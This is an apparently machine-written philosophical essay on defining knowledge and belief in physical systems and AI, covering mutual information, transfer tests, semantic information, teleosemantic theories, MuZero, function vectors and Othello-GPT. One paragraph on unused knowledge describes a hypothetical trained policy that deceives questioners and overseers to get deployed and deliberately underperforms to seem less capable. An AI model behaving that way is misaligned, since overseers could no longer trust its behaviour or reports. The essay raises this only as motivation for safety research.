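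The idea that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region comes to resemble its surroundings covers only some cases. It works for a paper chart of a coastline, whose marks have the same layout as the coast, but not for the same chart stored as a computer file, because the memory cells look nothing like a coast.

Mutual information avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the computer encodes the chart. Suppose a computer in the container uses a camera to find an object and stores its location. If an experimenter repeated this many times with the object in different places, the state of the computer's memory would vary with the object's position. But light bouncing off the object also hits the case that houses the computer, and each photon may shift an electron or break a chemical bond there. In principle, the case could have as much mutual information with the object's position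 as the memory has. The case is like the delivery robot's casing, which cools when the door is open. By this measure, even a rock has complete self-knowledge, because everything has perfect mutual information with itself.

Flint then tried to rule out stray traces like those in the computer's case. The electrons in a memory cell can have a vast number of arrangements, but engineers sort these into two groups, high and low. Someone who knows every cell's current group can predict each cell's next group without knowing anything about individual electrons. Flint calls a grouping with this property a digital abstraction layer. The four bases of DNA are another example. Flint proposes counting only the mutual information between these groups and the world, which includes what is in a computer's memory and leaves out the marks on its case.

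The counterexample is a computer that records everything its camera sees. By this definition, it has at least as much knowledge as a computer that turns the same images into a model of its surroundings. Processing the recording can't increase this knowledge, because nothing computed from a recording can have more mutual information with the world than the recording had. Suppose the delivery robot works out from a month of corridor video that the caretaker locks the door at six, then deletes the video and keeps the rule. It loses most of its information about that month, but it is much better prepared to plan a route than when it had only the video. Flint would be mildly concerned to find that a robot vacuum cleaner had stored its sensor data, and much more concerned to find that it had derived sophisticated models of human psychology from them.

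### Moving the agent

Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021) discusses the proposal that knowledge is whatever brings about effective, goal-directed action. This proposal is hard to state without relying on an observer's impression that an action was well informed.

Flint starts with a computer that has to send a message to a satellite but has only enough power to send it once. At first it has no information about where the satellite is, and its chance of eventually succeeding is about the same wherever the satellite is. It listens for radio signals and combines them into an estimate of the satellite's position. As the estimate becomes more precise, the computer's success depends more on the satellite actually being there. Learning has in this sense made the computer *less* robust, because just before it transmits, it will do very well if the estimate is right and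 fail if it is wrong.

That may sound backwards, since people usually think of knowledge as giving them more options. Flint considers someone who grows up in a community without technology and then learns to use a search engine. This person can now find food, housing and health care in many situations. But they would do worse than before in a world where search engines gave false answers, and there are many more ways for a search engine to be wrong than to be right. Depending on the search engine does no harm as long as the world is the way the person believes it is.

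Flint turns this into a test, which goes as follows:

1. Put the agent in an environment and let it run for a while.
2. Move it without warning into a different environment of a similar kind, and measure how well it performs there.
3. Measure how well it would have performed in the new environment if it had been there from the start.
4. Repeat this with many similar environments. The more the moved agent systematically falls short, the more knowledge it had accumulated about the environment it came from.

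If $V(e')$ is the agent's performance when it starts in environment $e'$, and $V(e\to e')$ is its performance when someone moves it there from $e$, the test measures the average of

$$V(e') - V(e\to e').$$

The satellite tracker scores zero if someone moves it before it has received any signals. If they move it just before it transmits, to a world where the satellite is on the other side of the sky, it sends its only message to the wrong place. It would probably have succeeded if it had been in that world all along.

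Flint also applies the test to three go-karts. A computer drives the first, using a camera to estimate the shape of the next bend and plan for it. If someone freezes the world as this kart enters a right-hand bend and substitutes a left-hand one, the kart handles the new bend badly, because it is already partly committed to turning right and needs several observations to detect the change. The second kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, then corrects itself slightly and carries on. It does as well after the substitution as it would have if the bend had always been left-handed, so it has accumulated no knowledge of the course. The third kart drives the same way as the second but stores the readings of many sensors on a hard drive. It may have more mutual information with the course than the first kart, but the substitution doesn't affect its driving either. The test therefore gives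 the right answer in this case, where the earlier proposals failed.

It also gives the right answer about the delivery robot. Suppose the robot looks at the lamp, sets off and doesn't look again. If someone swaps an open door for a locked one as the robot leaves, the trip takes 10 minutes instead of the 6 it would have taken had the door been locked from the start. If someone swaps a locked door for an open one, the trip takes 6 minutes when it could have taken 2. Either way the robot loses 4 minutes. The robot that keeps a log and always takes the detour loses no time from either swap.

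The test's score sometimes seems too high. A dog that has grown a thick winter coat will do worse if someone flies it to the tropics than if it had lived there all year. The coat carries information about the climate and affects how the dog gets on, but few people would say that the dog came to know it was winter by growing it. Any slow adaptation will raise the score, whether or not the agent uses it to choose what to do. The score can also be too low. A kart that noticed the new bend almost at once would score lower than one that took longer, even if its model of the old bend was just as good. Flint replies to a related worry that one can still fool a more sophisticated kart as long as its model takes time to build. That seems right, but it means the score partly measures how slowly the agent learns.

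### A map that nobody used

Flint gave up the proposal because of a different case, in which the crew of a sailing ship draw an accurate map of a coastline but the ship sinks before anyone uses or shares it. Nobody's actions depended on the map, so moving the ship to another coast would have revealed nothing. Yet anyone who had gone aboard would have seen the crew drawing an accurate map, and Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that this was knowledge.

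According to one commenter on the post, this intuition clearly comes from expecting someone to be around who can read maps, which is why people count a map as knowledge before they have seen anyone use it. On this view, the arrangement of an object's atoms doesn't always show whether it contains knowledge, because that also depends on who might come along and read it.

Another commenter objected to Flint that if the map counts because somebody could have picked it up and used it, the sensor recordings on the go-kart's hard drive should count too, because somebody could have taken them out of the kart. The two differ in how much work is left to do, since a driver can steer by a map straight away but would have to compute the shape of the track from the recordings.

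One suggestion in the comments accounts for this by defining knowledge relative to an agent. The map contains knowledge of the coastline for a helmsman to the extent that he can adjust his steering to the coastline by looking at the map instead of the coast. Ten thousand hours of film shot from ships would also contain this knowledge, but less accessibly, because he would have to watch the film before he could steer by it. The commenter judged whether a helmsman is actually *using* the map by comparing the range of conditions in which he reaches a village on time with and without it. If he is using it, the range is smaller without the map, and seeing the coast adds little to the range when he has the map but a lot when he doesn't.

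The commenter admitted that the definition of what a helmsman *could* use is harder to complete. Moving the map onto his ship barely changes him. But if he is on the far side of the world, he has no use for the map even when he is holding it, and an observer would have to change the helmsman's goals to get him to use it. If the definition allows any change of goals, it risks counting almost everything as knowledge for somebody.

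The alignment researcher John Wentworth commented with a model that deals with this fairly neatly, though he offered it as an account of what economic agents know and didn't discuss the ship. In his model, the agent chooses an action for every possible state of the world, rather than receiving information and then choosing an action, as agents are normally pictured. A lack of information is a constraint on that choice, because an agent that can't distinguish two worlds has to act the same way in both. A medieval smith would like to treat iron differently according to its composition, but if he can't tell two kinds apart, he has to treat them alike. If somebody hands him a paper marked with a different symbol for each composition, and he can act on the symbols, the constraint disappears.

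Mathematicians who study planning under uncertainty use the same constraint and call it nonanticipativity. *A Distributed Algorithm for Multi-scale Multi-stage Stochastic Programs* (2021), which applies it to decisions about electricity capacity, writes it as

$$x_t^{s}=x_t^{s'}$$

for any two scenarios $s$ and $s'$ that look the same up to stage $t$. Here $x_t^s$ is the decision that the planner makes at stage $t$ in scenario $s$. The planner may choose differently only once something observable has separated the scenarios.

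With this constraint, we can calculate the value of the robot's information in minutes saved. If the robot can't tell an open door from a locked one, and the door is open half the time, the trip takes 6 minutes on average by either route. If the robot can tell, it takes the door when it is open and the detour when it is locked, which averages $\tfrac12\times 2+\tfrac12\times 6=4$ minutes. One bit therefore saves 2 minutes a trip on average. If the door is instead open on 90% of mornings, a robot that can't tell should always try the door, which averages 2.8 minutes, while one that can tell averages 2.4. The log then contains about 0.47 bits, roughly half as many as before, but they save only 0.4 minutes a trip, a fifth as much.

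On Wentworth's model, the map on the ship is information for the crew because they could have steered differently along a different coast, even if they never did. The observer still has to decide what an agent could have done. If the delivery robot's program can read the log but never does, the constraint has arguably gone. The constraint remains if the log is on a disk that the program has no means of reading, even if an engineer could learn something from the disk.

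### Why unused knowledge matters

Flint's test misses unused knowledge. That may not matter to someone who only wants to explain what a system has done, but it matters more to a safety researcher, who wants to know what a system could do before it does it. In the opening post of the sequence, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Flint is concerned with policies that come from large-scale training and whose inner workings nobody understands. Such a policy might learn that it is being trained, work out what its overseers want to see, and produce it so that it gets deployed. To do this, it would first need to know a good deal about its training. Asking it what it knows won't help if it is trying to deceive the people who ask, and offering it bets might not either, because it could deliberately lose money to seem less capable.

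Flint therefore hoped for a definition that researchers could apply to a system's internals. The go-kart test isn't one, since it measures performance. Researchers could run it on many tasks before deployment, but a policy that had knowledge and didn't use it on any of them would look the same as a policy without that knowledge. Reading the internals has the opposite weakness, since a probe can pick up information that the system has no way of using. Flint wanted to detect information that the system isn't using but could use without much further work. Wentworth's model describes this kind of information well but doesn't provide a way to find it inside a trained network.

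### Scrambling the connection

Someone has to choose the measure of performance that Flint's test needs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, wanted to avoid relying on a goal assigned by an outside scientist. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. To find it, they break the connection between the system and its environment and see whether the system still lasts.

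One example is a population of birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where. If someone moved each bird to a random forest, its memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more of the birds would die over the next year. In contrast, swapping rocks between fields has hardly any effect on how many crumble to dust in a year. A hurricane needs a warm ocean but doesn't need information about it, so swapping hurricanes between places with a warm ocean and a cool atmosphere would have hardly any effect on how many dissipate within an hour.

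In the mathematics, $p(x,y)$ is the joint probability of the system's initial state and the environment's. Scrambling replaces it with $p(x)p(y)$, which leaves each side as it was and removes all the mutual information between them. A viability function $V$ measures how well the system is keeping itself going at some later time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use the negative of the entropy of the system's states, on the grounds that a living thing can be alive in only a tiny fraction of the ways its atoms could be arranged, so a system whose state has become very uncertain is probably dead. The value of the information is

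$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}.$$

This shows that some of the information matters, but not which. Suppose an animal knows which of two places contains food and also has 1,000 bits about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. It has 1,001 bits of mutual information, and only one of them is meaningful in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense. To identify that bit, they consider every way of partially scrambling the connection and choose the one that destroys the most information while leaving viability unchanged. The remaining mutual information is the semantic information.

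They worked this out for a simulated agent that starts in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent knows exactly where the food is, so it has $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits of information. But it can eat anything within one step, so it doesn't matter whether the food is in the second, third or fourth location. Merging those three leaves about 1.37 bits, and the agent survives just as well.

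Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the method to a more realistic simulation. A forager moves across a plane, burning fuel, and turns towards food whenever its sensor detects some. They added noise to the sensor's direction reading at 200 levels and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each. Noise below a threshold had almost no effect on how long the forager lived, but above it the forager's expected lifetime fell sharply. A forager that sets off at slightly the wrong angle still passes close enough to the food to collect it, so semantic information can be much coarser than what the sensor detects. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review of work on information in living systems, treats this threshold as one of the main findings so far and describes a flow-reactor experiment that researchers could try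 next.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure improves on mutual information partly because it isn't symmetrical. A bacterium that swims towards food has semantic information about the liquid around it, but the liquid has none about the bacterium, because it doesn't depend on the bacterium to continue existing. They also say that the measure allows for misrepresentation, which happens when $\Delta V$ is negative, as with a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. But a false belief involves a different kind of mistake. The mutant detects the food accurately and does the wrong thing every time, while a robot fooled by a faulty lamp one morning is wrong only that morning and may still benefit from the lamp overall. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the content of a state as a probability distribution over the environment given that state. If the door is open on 95% of the mornings when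 the robot detects green, a morning when it detects green and the door is locked is unusual, but the definition doesn't make it an error.

This account also depends on a choice of goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist picks the viability function, the timescale and the boundary between system and environment. They reply that a viability function applies to any physical system, even a rock or a galaxy, and that nearly any other goal requires staying in existence. This is plausible for bacteria, but survival is a poor guide to which information matters for machines that other people maintain. Suppose the robot has to reach a charging point beyond the door and its battery lasts 7 minutes. If someone scrambles the lamp so that it is green at random on half of all mornings, the robot will go to a locked door on a quarter of them and run out of power. If viability is the chance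 of reaching the charger, the robot's one bit about the door is semantic information. With a 12-minute battery the robot would always arrive, so the same bit would not be semantic information, even though it still determined the route every morning and scrambling it would still add 2 minutes to the average trip. Most of the information a language model uses to answer questions would not qualify either, because answering correctly doesn't keep the model running.

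One can keep the scrambling and measure its effect on delivery times, or on whatever else the system does. This gives up Kolchinsky and Wolpert's aim of finding meaning without relying on an outsider's goals, but it fits action-guiding information much better. It doesn't show whether a system has beliefs, however. A robot with a fixed rule about the lamp and one that compares expected times would both lose 2 minutes from a scrambled lamp if neither could tell that it was faulty, and both would lose 4 minutes in Flint's test. To tell them apart, an observer would have to change the robots' goals or examine how each one uses the lamp to choose a route.

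## Representations that describe and representations that direct

Scrambling the lamp above the door shows that the delivery robot depends on the connection between lamp and door, but not what would make the robot wrong if the lamp shone green one morning while the door was locked. To call that a mistake, we need a standard that the state in the robot's memory fails to meet. Several philosophers have looked for that standard in the reasons why such a state came to affect behaviour.

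### Recruited for what it indicates

Fred Dretske started from natural signs, such as smoke. As Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain, he held that a state $s$ carries the information that $q$ when

$$P(q\mid s)=1,$$

provided that certain background conditions hold. A sign in this sense can never be false. If the smoke comes from a stage machine, it just doesn't carry the information that something is burning. Beliefs can be false, so Dretske had to add something to turn a sign into a representation, and what he added was a history of learning.

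The philosopher Stephen Stich illustrates Dretske's theory with a rat in a box, where pressing a bar produces food if a light is on. The rat starts with an internal state, C, that indicates that the light is on but has no connection to the bar. As the rat learns, C comes to cause bar-pressing, and it does so *because* it indicates the light. If C had come and gone regardless of the light, pressing the bar when C was present would have produced food no more often than pressing it at random, and the link wouldn't have formed. Because C now has the function of indicating that the light is on, it can misrepresent the light, as it does when something else triggers it in the dark. Stich adds that on Dretske's theory C is now a belief, or at least a proto-belief.

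The robot could acquire a representation in the same way. Suppose engineers train it by trial and error, and its memory holds a number that rises whenever the camera detects green. At first the number has no effect on what the robot does. But going to the door saves time only when the number is high, so training strengthens the link between a high number and going to the door. From then on, a high number in front of a locked door is an error, because the number isn't performing the function that training gave it. The temperature of the robot's casing can't be in error about the door, however closely it follows the draught, because training never gave it a function.

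A state can also carry information and cause behaviour without the information having anything to do with the behaviour. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes his example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant nothing. Similarly, suppose a high number in the robot heats a chip, and the heat makes a worn wheel stick, so that the robot veers towards the door. The number carries information about the door and causes the veering, which would stop if an engineer lowered the number by hand. But the robot would veer whatever the number indicated. Intervening on a state can therefore show that the state affects behaviour without showing that its information does.

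The number would move the robot the same way today whatever its past, so one might object that its history can't matter to what happens now. Dretske could agree, because he wanted to explain why the number came to produce *that* movement and not some other. The information the number carries helps explain this. So meaning has a real part in the explanation, though perhaps a smaller one than people have in mind when they say that somebody went to the fridge because they thought there was a drink in it.

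### Inventories, shopping lists and hens

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, puts more weight on the mechanisms that use a representation. Her account relies on proper functions. A thing's proper function is roughly what things of its type have done that explains why more of them continue to be produced. They needn't do it often, and the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of an eye. On her account, a descriptive representation represents the condition that must hold for the mechanisms that use it to perform their own proper functions in the normal way. For example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet helps its owner stay dry only if the umbrella is there.

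This allows a state to represent something it indicates unreliably. Suppose one of the robot's states makes it slow down near the door. Nineteen times out of twenty this achieves nothing, but the other time there is a person behind the door and slowing down prevents a collision. If the engineers kept the state because it prevents these collisions, it represents a person behind the door. It is hard to see how the state could ever have carried that information on Dretske's definition.

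Other representations, such as desires and blueprints, are directive. They have the function of guiding their users to bring about the conditions they represent, and they can have this function even if, like many desires, they never succeed. Millikan borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which the same list of groceries can serve as an inventory or as a shopping list. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the error is in the list when it is an inventory and in the bag's contents when it is a shopping list.

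A hen's food call both describes and directs. It brings the chicks to the food, which is the effect that explains why hens make it, so its directive content is roughly "come here and eat". But coming benefits the chicks only if there is food, so the call also has the descriptive content "there is food here". Millikan calls such states pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The call leads the chick straight to running, without the chick forming a belief about where the food is, combining it with a desire to eat and concluding that it should run over. For this reason she regards pushmi-pullyu representations as more primitive than descriptions or directives. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, which requires some capacity for practical inference.

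Millikan thinks people have pushmi-pullyu states too. An intention to go to the bank tomorrow leads a person to go, and they can also use it as a description of tomorrow when they plan the rest of the day.

Millikan's theory needs one mechanism that produces a representation and another that uses it. These can be hard to pick out in a brain, and would be no easier to find in a network with dozens of layers. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, does not require them. He starts from a system's task function, an outcome that the system produces across a range of circumstances and that has been stabilised by evolution, by learning or by contributing to the organism's survival. On his account, a state represents a condition when its relation to that condition helps to explain how the system performs its task function, and does so directly rather than through some further relation.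 The relation may be a correlation or, as with a map, a match in structure.

Shea's account gives the engineer a reason to say that the robot's number represents the door. The number correlates with both the green lamp and the open door, but the robot arrives quickly because the door is open. The lamp's colour helps only because it correlates with the door being open. Other theories in the same family give a different answer. Goldstein and Levinstein mention Karen Neander's view that the states toads use for hunting flies represent small, dark, moving objects, and by similar reasoning the robot's number might represent green light. Both descriptions predict that the robot would treat a locked door as open if a green lantern hung beside it, but the robot would be wrong about something only if its number represents the door.

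Shea also distinguishes states that describe from states that direct. A state has directive content if it helps the system succeed by producing a condition, and descriptive content if success depends on the condition holding, whether or not the state produced it. For example, before someone lifts an arm out to the side, muscles in the legs and pelvis respond to the command that will raise the arm by tightening to keep the body balanced. The command is a directive for the arm, but for the legs it describes where the arm will soon be, and it would work just as well for balance if it only detected that the arm was going up.

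In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that theories like Millikan's make *every* representation pushmi-pullyu. As Shea sets out the argument, even the most belief-like state is supposed to prompt some range of behaviours, so its directive content would be to do the first, or the second, or the third, and so on. Shea replies that such a long disjunction is unlikely to explain why a system succeeds at anything, so on his account it doesn't count as content. That seems right, and it leaves room for purely descriptive representations. But Shea offers his theory for states simpler than the beliefs and desires of whole people, and he says he doesn't know whether it extends to those.

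### Same information, different goal

Chicks that answer a food call have representations, but few people would say that this alone shows they have beliefs. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny wrote that an animal comes closer to belief when it has decoupled representations. These are internal states that track some aspect of the world but don't have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. His example was a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle and, depending on the circumstances, may hide, get ready to fight or become more alert.

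In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, Papineau (2004) points out a weakness in counting responses, which Sterelny himself had noted. A monkey that responds to eagles in different ways may have one state for a distant eagle and another for an eagle about to strike, each with a single response. Papineau suggests asking instead whether a representation leads to different responses when combined with different *motivations*. An animal that sees a fruit tree may shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry, and a finer description of the tree would not explain the difference.

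Together these ideas turn Evans's point about the rat into a test of how belief-like a state is. The test is to change the system's goal while keeping its information the same, and see whether the same state now serves the new goal.

Suppose two robots come to a junction with a door straight ahead and a detour to the left. In the first robot, a red lamp produces a "turn left here" state that controls the wheels. This is a pushmi-pullyu state, since it produces a left turn, and that turn helps with deliveries only if the door is locked. In the second robot, a red lamp produces a "door locked" state, which the robot uses to work out how long each route will take. On delivery rounds, both robots turn left whenever the lamp is red. Then the caretaker gives each of them a key and tells it to take the key to any locked door. When the lamp is red, the second robot now drives straight on to the door,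 while the first still turns left, away from it.

We can write the second robot's choice as

$$a^*(s,g)=\arg\max_a \sum_x P(x\mid s)\,U_g(a,x),$$

where $x$ is the condition of the door, $s$ is the robot's state, and $U_g(a,x)$ measures how well action $a$ serves goal $g$ when the door is in condition $x$. A new goal changes $U_g$ but leaves $P(x\mid s)$ alone, so whatever the robot has learned about the door carries over. The first robot's choice is just $a=f(s)$, which doesn't depend on the goal.

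This test is easy to run badly because a robot might handle both jobs using two separate states, much as a frog uses different visual information for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping from threats. Papineau reports that damage to the frog's visual system can remove one of these abilities without the others. To rule out separate states, engineers can set the robot's "door locked" state to "open" by hand while the lamp is still red. If both jobs depend on that state, the robot should now go straight on when it has a parcel and pass the door by when it has the key.

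The new goal should also be one for which the system hasn't had separate training. Papineau imagines a rat that has learned to press a lever at the sound of a bell when it is hungry and to pull a chain at the same sound when it is thirsty. He counts its representation of the bell as decoupled. But the rat may simply have learned two links, much as a programmer could give the first robot one rule for parcels and another for keys. A list of rules can imitate the equation above for every goal on the list, so goals that nobody prepared for are much better evidence. (There are theorems that start from a similar thought and connect success at many goals with having a model of the world.)

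If engineers connect the "turn left here" state to a flashing light that warns pedestrians, the state also describes what the robot is about to do, as the command that raises an arm does. That makes it a little more belief-like about the robot's next turn but no more belief-like about the door, so we have to run the test for each proposition separately.

Passing the test is not enough for belief either. Shea discusses cells in a rat's brain that are active when the rat is in particular places. When the rat plans a route, the same cells become active in sequence while it stays where it is, and Shea thinks this activity may amount to the rat supposing that it is at each place in turn. A supposition can help with any number of goals, so the "door locked" state must also be in the belief box to count as a belief.

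Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, applies a similar idea to directives. Ward argues that a directive representation can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. For example, someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. A state that always produces the same behaviour is only a trigger, like the nerve cell that makes a muscle contract. Shea disagrees because he thinks a motor command can direct a movement without this flexibility. If a robot's "turn left here" state always sends the same current to the wheels, Ward would call it a trigger, but Shea could call it a directive. Ward's distinction is more useful for predicting how the robot will cope with a wet floor, because a robot whose state can produce only one pattern of current will skid.

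### MuZero's state and a language model's task

DeepMind's program MuZero, published in 2019, learned to play chess, Go and Atari games without being told the rules. One part of it turns what it observes into a list of numbers, its hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third predicts the policy, here a set of probabilities over moves, and the value, which is roughly the total reward to expect from there. MuZero plans by searching through imagined sequences of moves. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, its training minimises

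$$\sum_k\left[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\right].$$

The three terms compare the system's predictions of reward, value and policy $k$ steps ahead with the reward it received, an estimate of the value, and the move probabilities its search produced. The sum does not require the hidden state to match the board or to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

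MuZero's hidden state isn't tied to a single move, because the program can use it to compare many. The program may still do badly when the goal changes. Suppose engineers trained such a system to deliver parcels, and the door was sometimes locked and sometimes blocked by a cleaner's trolley. If the door route took 10 minutes in either case, the rewards, values and best moves would be the same, so training would not require the system to distinguish the two problems. If the system were then given a key, its hidden state might not indicate whether the door needed it. A trained state may well contain more than training requires. Researchers could test this by freezing the parts that produce and update the hidden state, training new predictions of reward, value and policy for the new job, and measuring how well they do.

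Language models also have states that direct more than they describe. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and colleagues gave models lists of words paired with their opposites, leaving out the opposite of the last word. They recorded the output of each attention head, one of the units that make up the attention step, at the end of each list and averaged it over many lists. Then they ran the models on lists with the pairs mixed up, inserted one head's average at a time, and selected the few heads whose averages did most to restore the right answers. The sum of those heads' averages is a function vector. When they added it to the activations for a new word with no examples, the model tended to give the word's opposite.

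A function vector looks like a directive. It sets a task, and the same vector leads to "cold" after "hot" and "down" after "up", so it has the flexibility that Ward requires. But it could also be a description. A model that predicts text has to identify the kind of text it is given, and the vector may carry the information that this is a list of opposites. Perhaps it is a pushmi-pullyu state, which both describes the list so far and directs what comes next. Changing the model's goal would help here as well. Researchers could add the vector and ask the model what the words in the list have in common. If it answered correctly without being shown any examples, the same state would be serving a second purpose.

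### Goldstein and Levinstein's two verdicts

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions that different theories place on representation: their states carry information, affect what the models do, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

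Probes on the model's activations could identify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. To check that the model used this information, the researchers edited the activations to change a square. The model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. The model also played equally well in a part of the game that the researchers had left out of training, which is evidence against memorisation.

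This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses information about the board and, on most of the theories above, that it represents the board. But Goldstein and Levinstein cite work suggesting that it computes its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules, which they think may make its behaviour look less psychological. It also hasn't faced the change-of-goal test, because it only predicts the next move and can't be asked to lose on purpose or say who is ahead. Its board state could therefore be a representation and still be closer to an instruction like "turn left here" than to a description like "door locked".

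General language models can take on new goals, and some of the evidence about them is more telling. Researchers who traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it activates candidate rhymes before it writes the line that leads to them, and that it combines separately stored facts to answer a question. It also uses many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, so those features aren't tied to any particular word.

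Goldstein and Levinstein are more tentative about whether models have stable dispositions to act, which they think beliefs and desires also require. Goldstein was less cautious when he and Kirk-Giannini argued that, on most theories, language agents have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein say producing text can count as action, since a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. Coding agents break a large job into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of what they believe about the code. But a user sets their goals, each session starts from nothing, and small changes in a prompt can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability the most serious problem.

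They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals, or a steady aim, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behaviour, with the model saying things it doesn't believe. Either could be true, but without independent evidence an observer could use either to explain away almost any inconsistency. The other two problems are less troubling. Some agents keep a memory between sessions, as the one that planned the Valentine's party did. And if users can set an agent's goals, the change-of-goal test is easier to run, because a researcher can leave the files unchanged and ask the agent to fix a bug, explain it or hide it.

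### Whether training gives anything a function

Dretske, Millikan and Shea all rely on functions, and one may doubt that training gives a network any. Millikan's proper functions belong to things that are copied because of what earlier copies did. A network's weights aren't produced by such copying. At each step, the training algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and makes that change.

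Goldstein and Levinstein accept that mutations are random and that training's changes aren't, but they don't think this matters, because in both cases an optimisation process creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This argument needs more support, since a ball rolling into a bowl also reduces a quantity, its height, and nobody thinks its position has a function. A better reply is that training preserves a pattern of weights because of how the pattern affects the network's performance, whereas nothing the ball does at the bottom of the bowl keeps it there. Dretske's rat shows that this kind of feedback doesn't require breeding, and Shea includes learning with feedback among the sources of functions. AI systems may even meet Millikan's requirement, since developers keep and copy the models that perform well.

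Her theory also addresses the worry that a particular pattern of activations may be completely new. A chameleon's skin may turn a shade that no chameleon has been before, but the shade still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism in its skin is for producing a matching colour.

A harder problem is that some states may be by-products of training. A state could carry information about the door, and even affect the route, without training having favoured it for that reason, like the number that warmed the chip. Experiments on a finished network may not reveal whether a state is a by-product, but researchers can sometimes watch the recruitment happen during training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network learning modular addition, the kind of sum people do on a clock face. It first memorised the training examples, so it answered all of them correctly but did badly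 on new ones. Over thousands of rounds of training, it developed a general method that places the numbers on a circle, and then lost the memorised answers. In this case there is good reason to say that the circular states exist because they help the network get sums right.

Shea's account also allows a model trained only to predict text to have states about things other than text. Othello-GPT is trained to predict the next move in a list, and it succeeds because its states correspond to the board.

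The dependence on history remains odd in extreme cases. Suppose a random number generator produced, by chance, exactly the weights of a trained network. Shea accepts that a system with no history has no task functions, and so no representations of the kind he describes, though he thinks it would start to acquire them after interacting even briefly with its surroundings. The change-of-goal test doesn't depend on history, so both networks would get the same result from the start.

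## Belief defined as acting on a proposition

To run the change-of-goal test properly, engineers have to find the state a robot uses and sometimes alter it by hand. Researchers who study deception in AI often can't do this, so some of them define belief in a way that lets them check for it from a system's actions alone. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, use a definition of this kind, which they take from earlier work by the AI researcher Francis Ward and colleagues. An agent believes a proposition if it meets two conditions:

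1. It acts as though it observes that the proposition is true.
2. It would act differently if it observed that the proposition was false.

The second clause is the responsiveness condition. To write the definition in symbols, let $a$ be what the agent does, $a_\phi$ what it would do if it observed that $\phi$ was true, and $a_{\neg\phi}$ what it would do if it observed that $\phi$ was false. The agent believes $\phi$ when

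$$a=a_\phi\quad\text{and}\quad a_\phi\neq a_{\neg\phi}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot can see the lamp but not the lock. The lamp is green, and the robot goes to the door. It would also go there if it saw that the door was open, and would take the 6-minute detour if it saw that the door was locked. So it believes that the door is open, and this belief may be false if the lamp is faulty.

Starace and colleagues report two consequences of the definition. First, an agent can't believe a proposition and its negation at the same time. To believe "open", the robot has to do what it would do on seeing an open door, and to believe "locked", it has to do what it would do on seeing a locked one. The second clause requires these actions to be different, so the robot can't do both. Second, an agent can't have a false belief about something it directly observes. A robot that sees a locked door does what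 it would do on seeing a locked door. By the second clause, this differs from what it would do on seeing an open one, so it doesn't believe the door is open. It can be wrong about the door only when it has to rely on something else, such as the lamp.

The first consequence depends on what counts as the action. Suppose the robot heads for the door while telling a visitor that the door is locked. Its route and words together match neither what it would do if it saw an open door nor what it would do if it saw a locked one, so it believes neither that the door is open nor that it is locked. Considered separately, the route suggests that it believes the door is open, while the words suggest that it believes the door is locked. Anyone trying to catch an AI system lying looks for this kind of mismatch, so they have to decide which actions to treat as evidence of its beliefs.

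### The twelve-minute detour

Suppose building work makes the detour 12 minutes long. Trying the door takes only 10 minutes even if it is locked, so the robot now goes to the door whatever it observes. Under the first clause alone, the robot would count as believing that the door is open, because it does what it would do on seeing an open door. For the same reason, it would also count as believing that the door is locked and that today is Tuesday. The second clause rules out all these beliefs. Starace and colleagues say that in such a case the agent's belief is "unidentifiable" from its behaviour.

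When the detour takes 6 minutes, the robot's choice depends on the door again, so saying that it believes the door is open rules out some of its possible choices. The robot's route can reveal a belief about the door only if the detour takes between 2 and 10 minutes. Researchers can check the second clause by changing what the system observes.

This clause is easy to forget when testing language models. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured whether models had logically coherent beliefs by asking sets of three questions, such as whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that answered yes to the first two was coherent if it also answered yes to the third, so a model that answered yes to everything would get a perfect score for coherence. The researchers measured accuracy separately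 and warn that answers to questions are limited evidence of belief. One could apply the responsiveness condition by telling the model about an invented species of blackbird that hatches without wings and checking whether its answer about that species is different.

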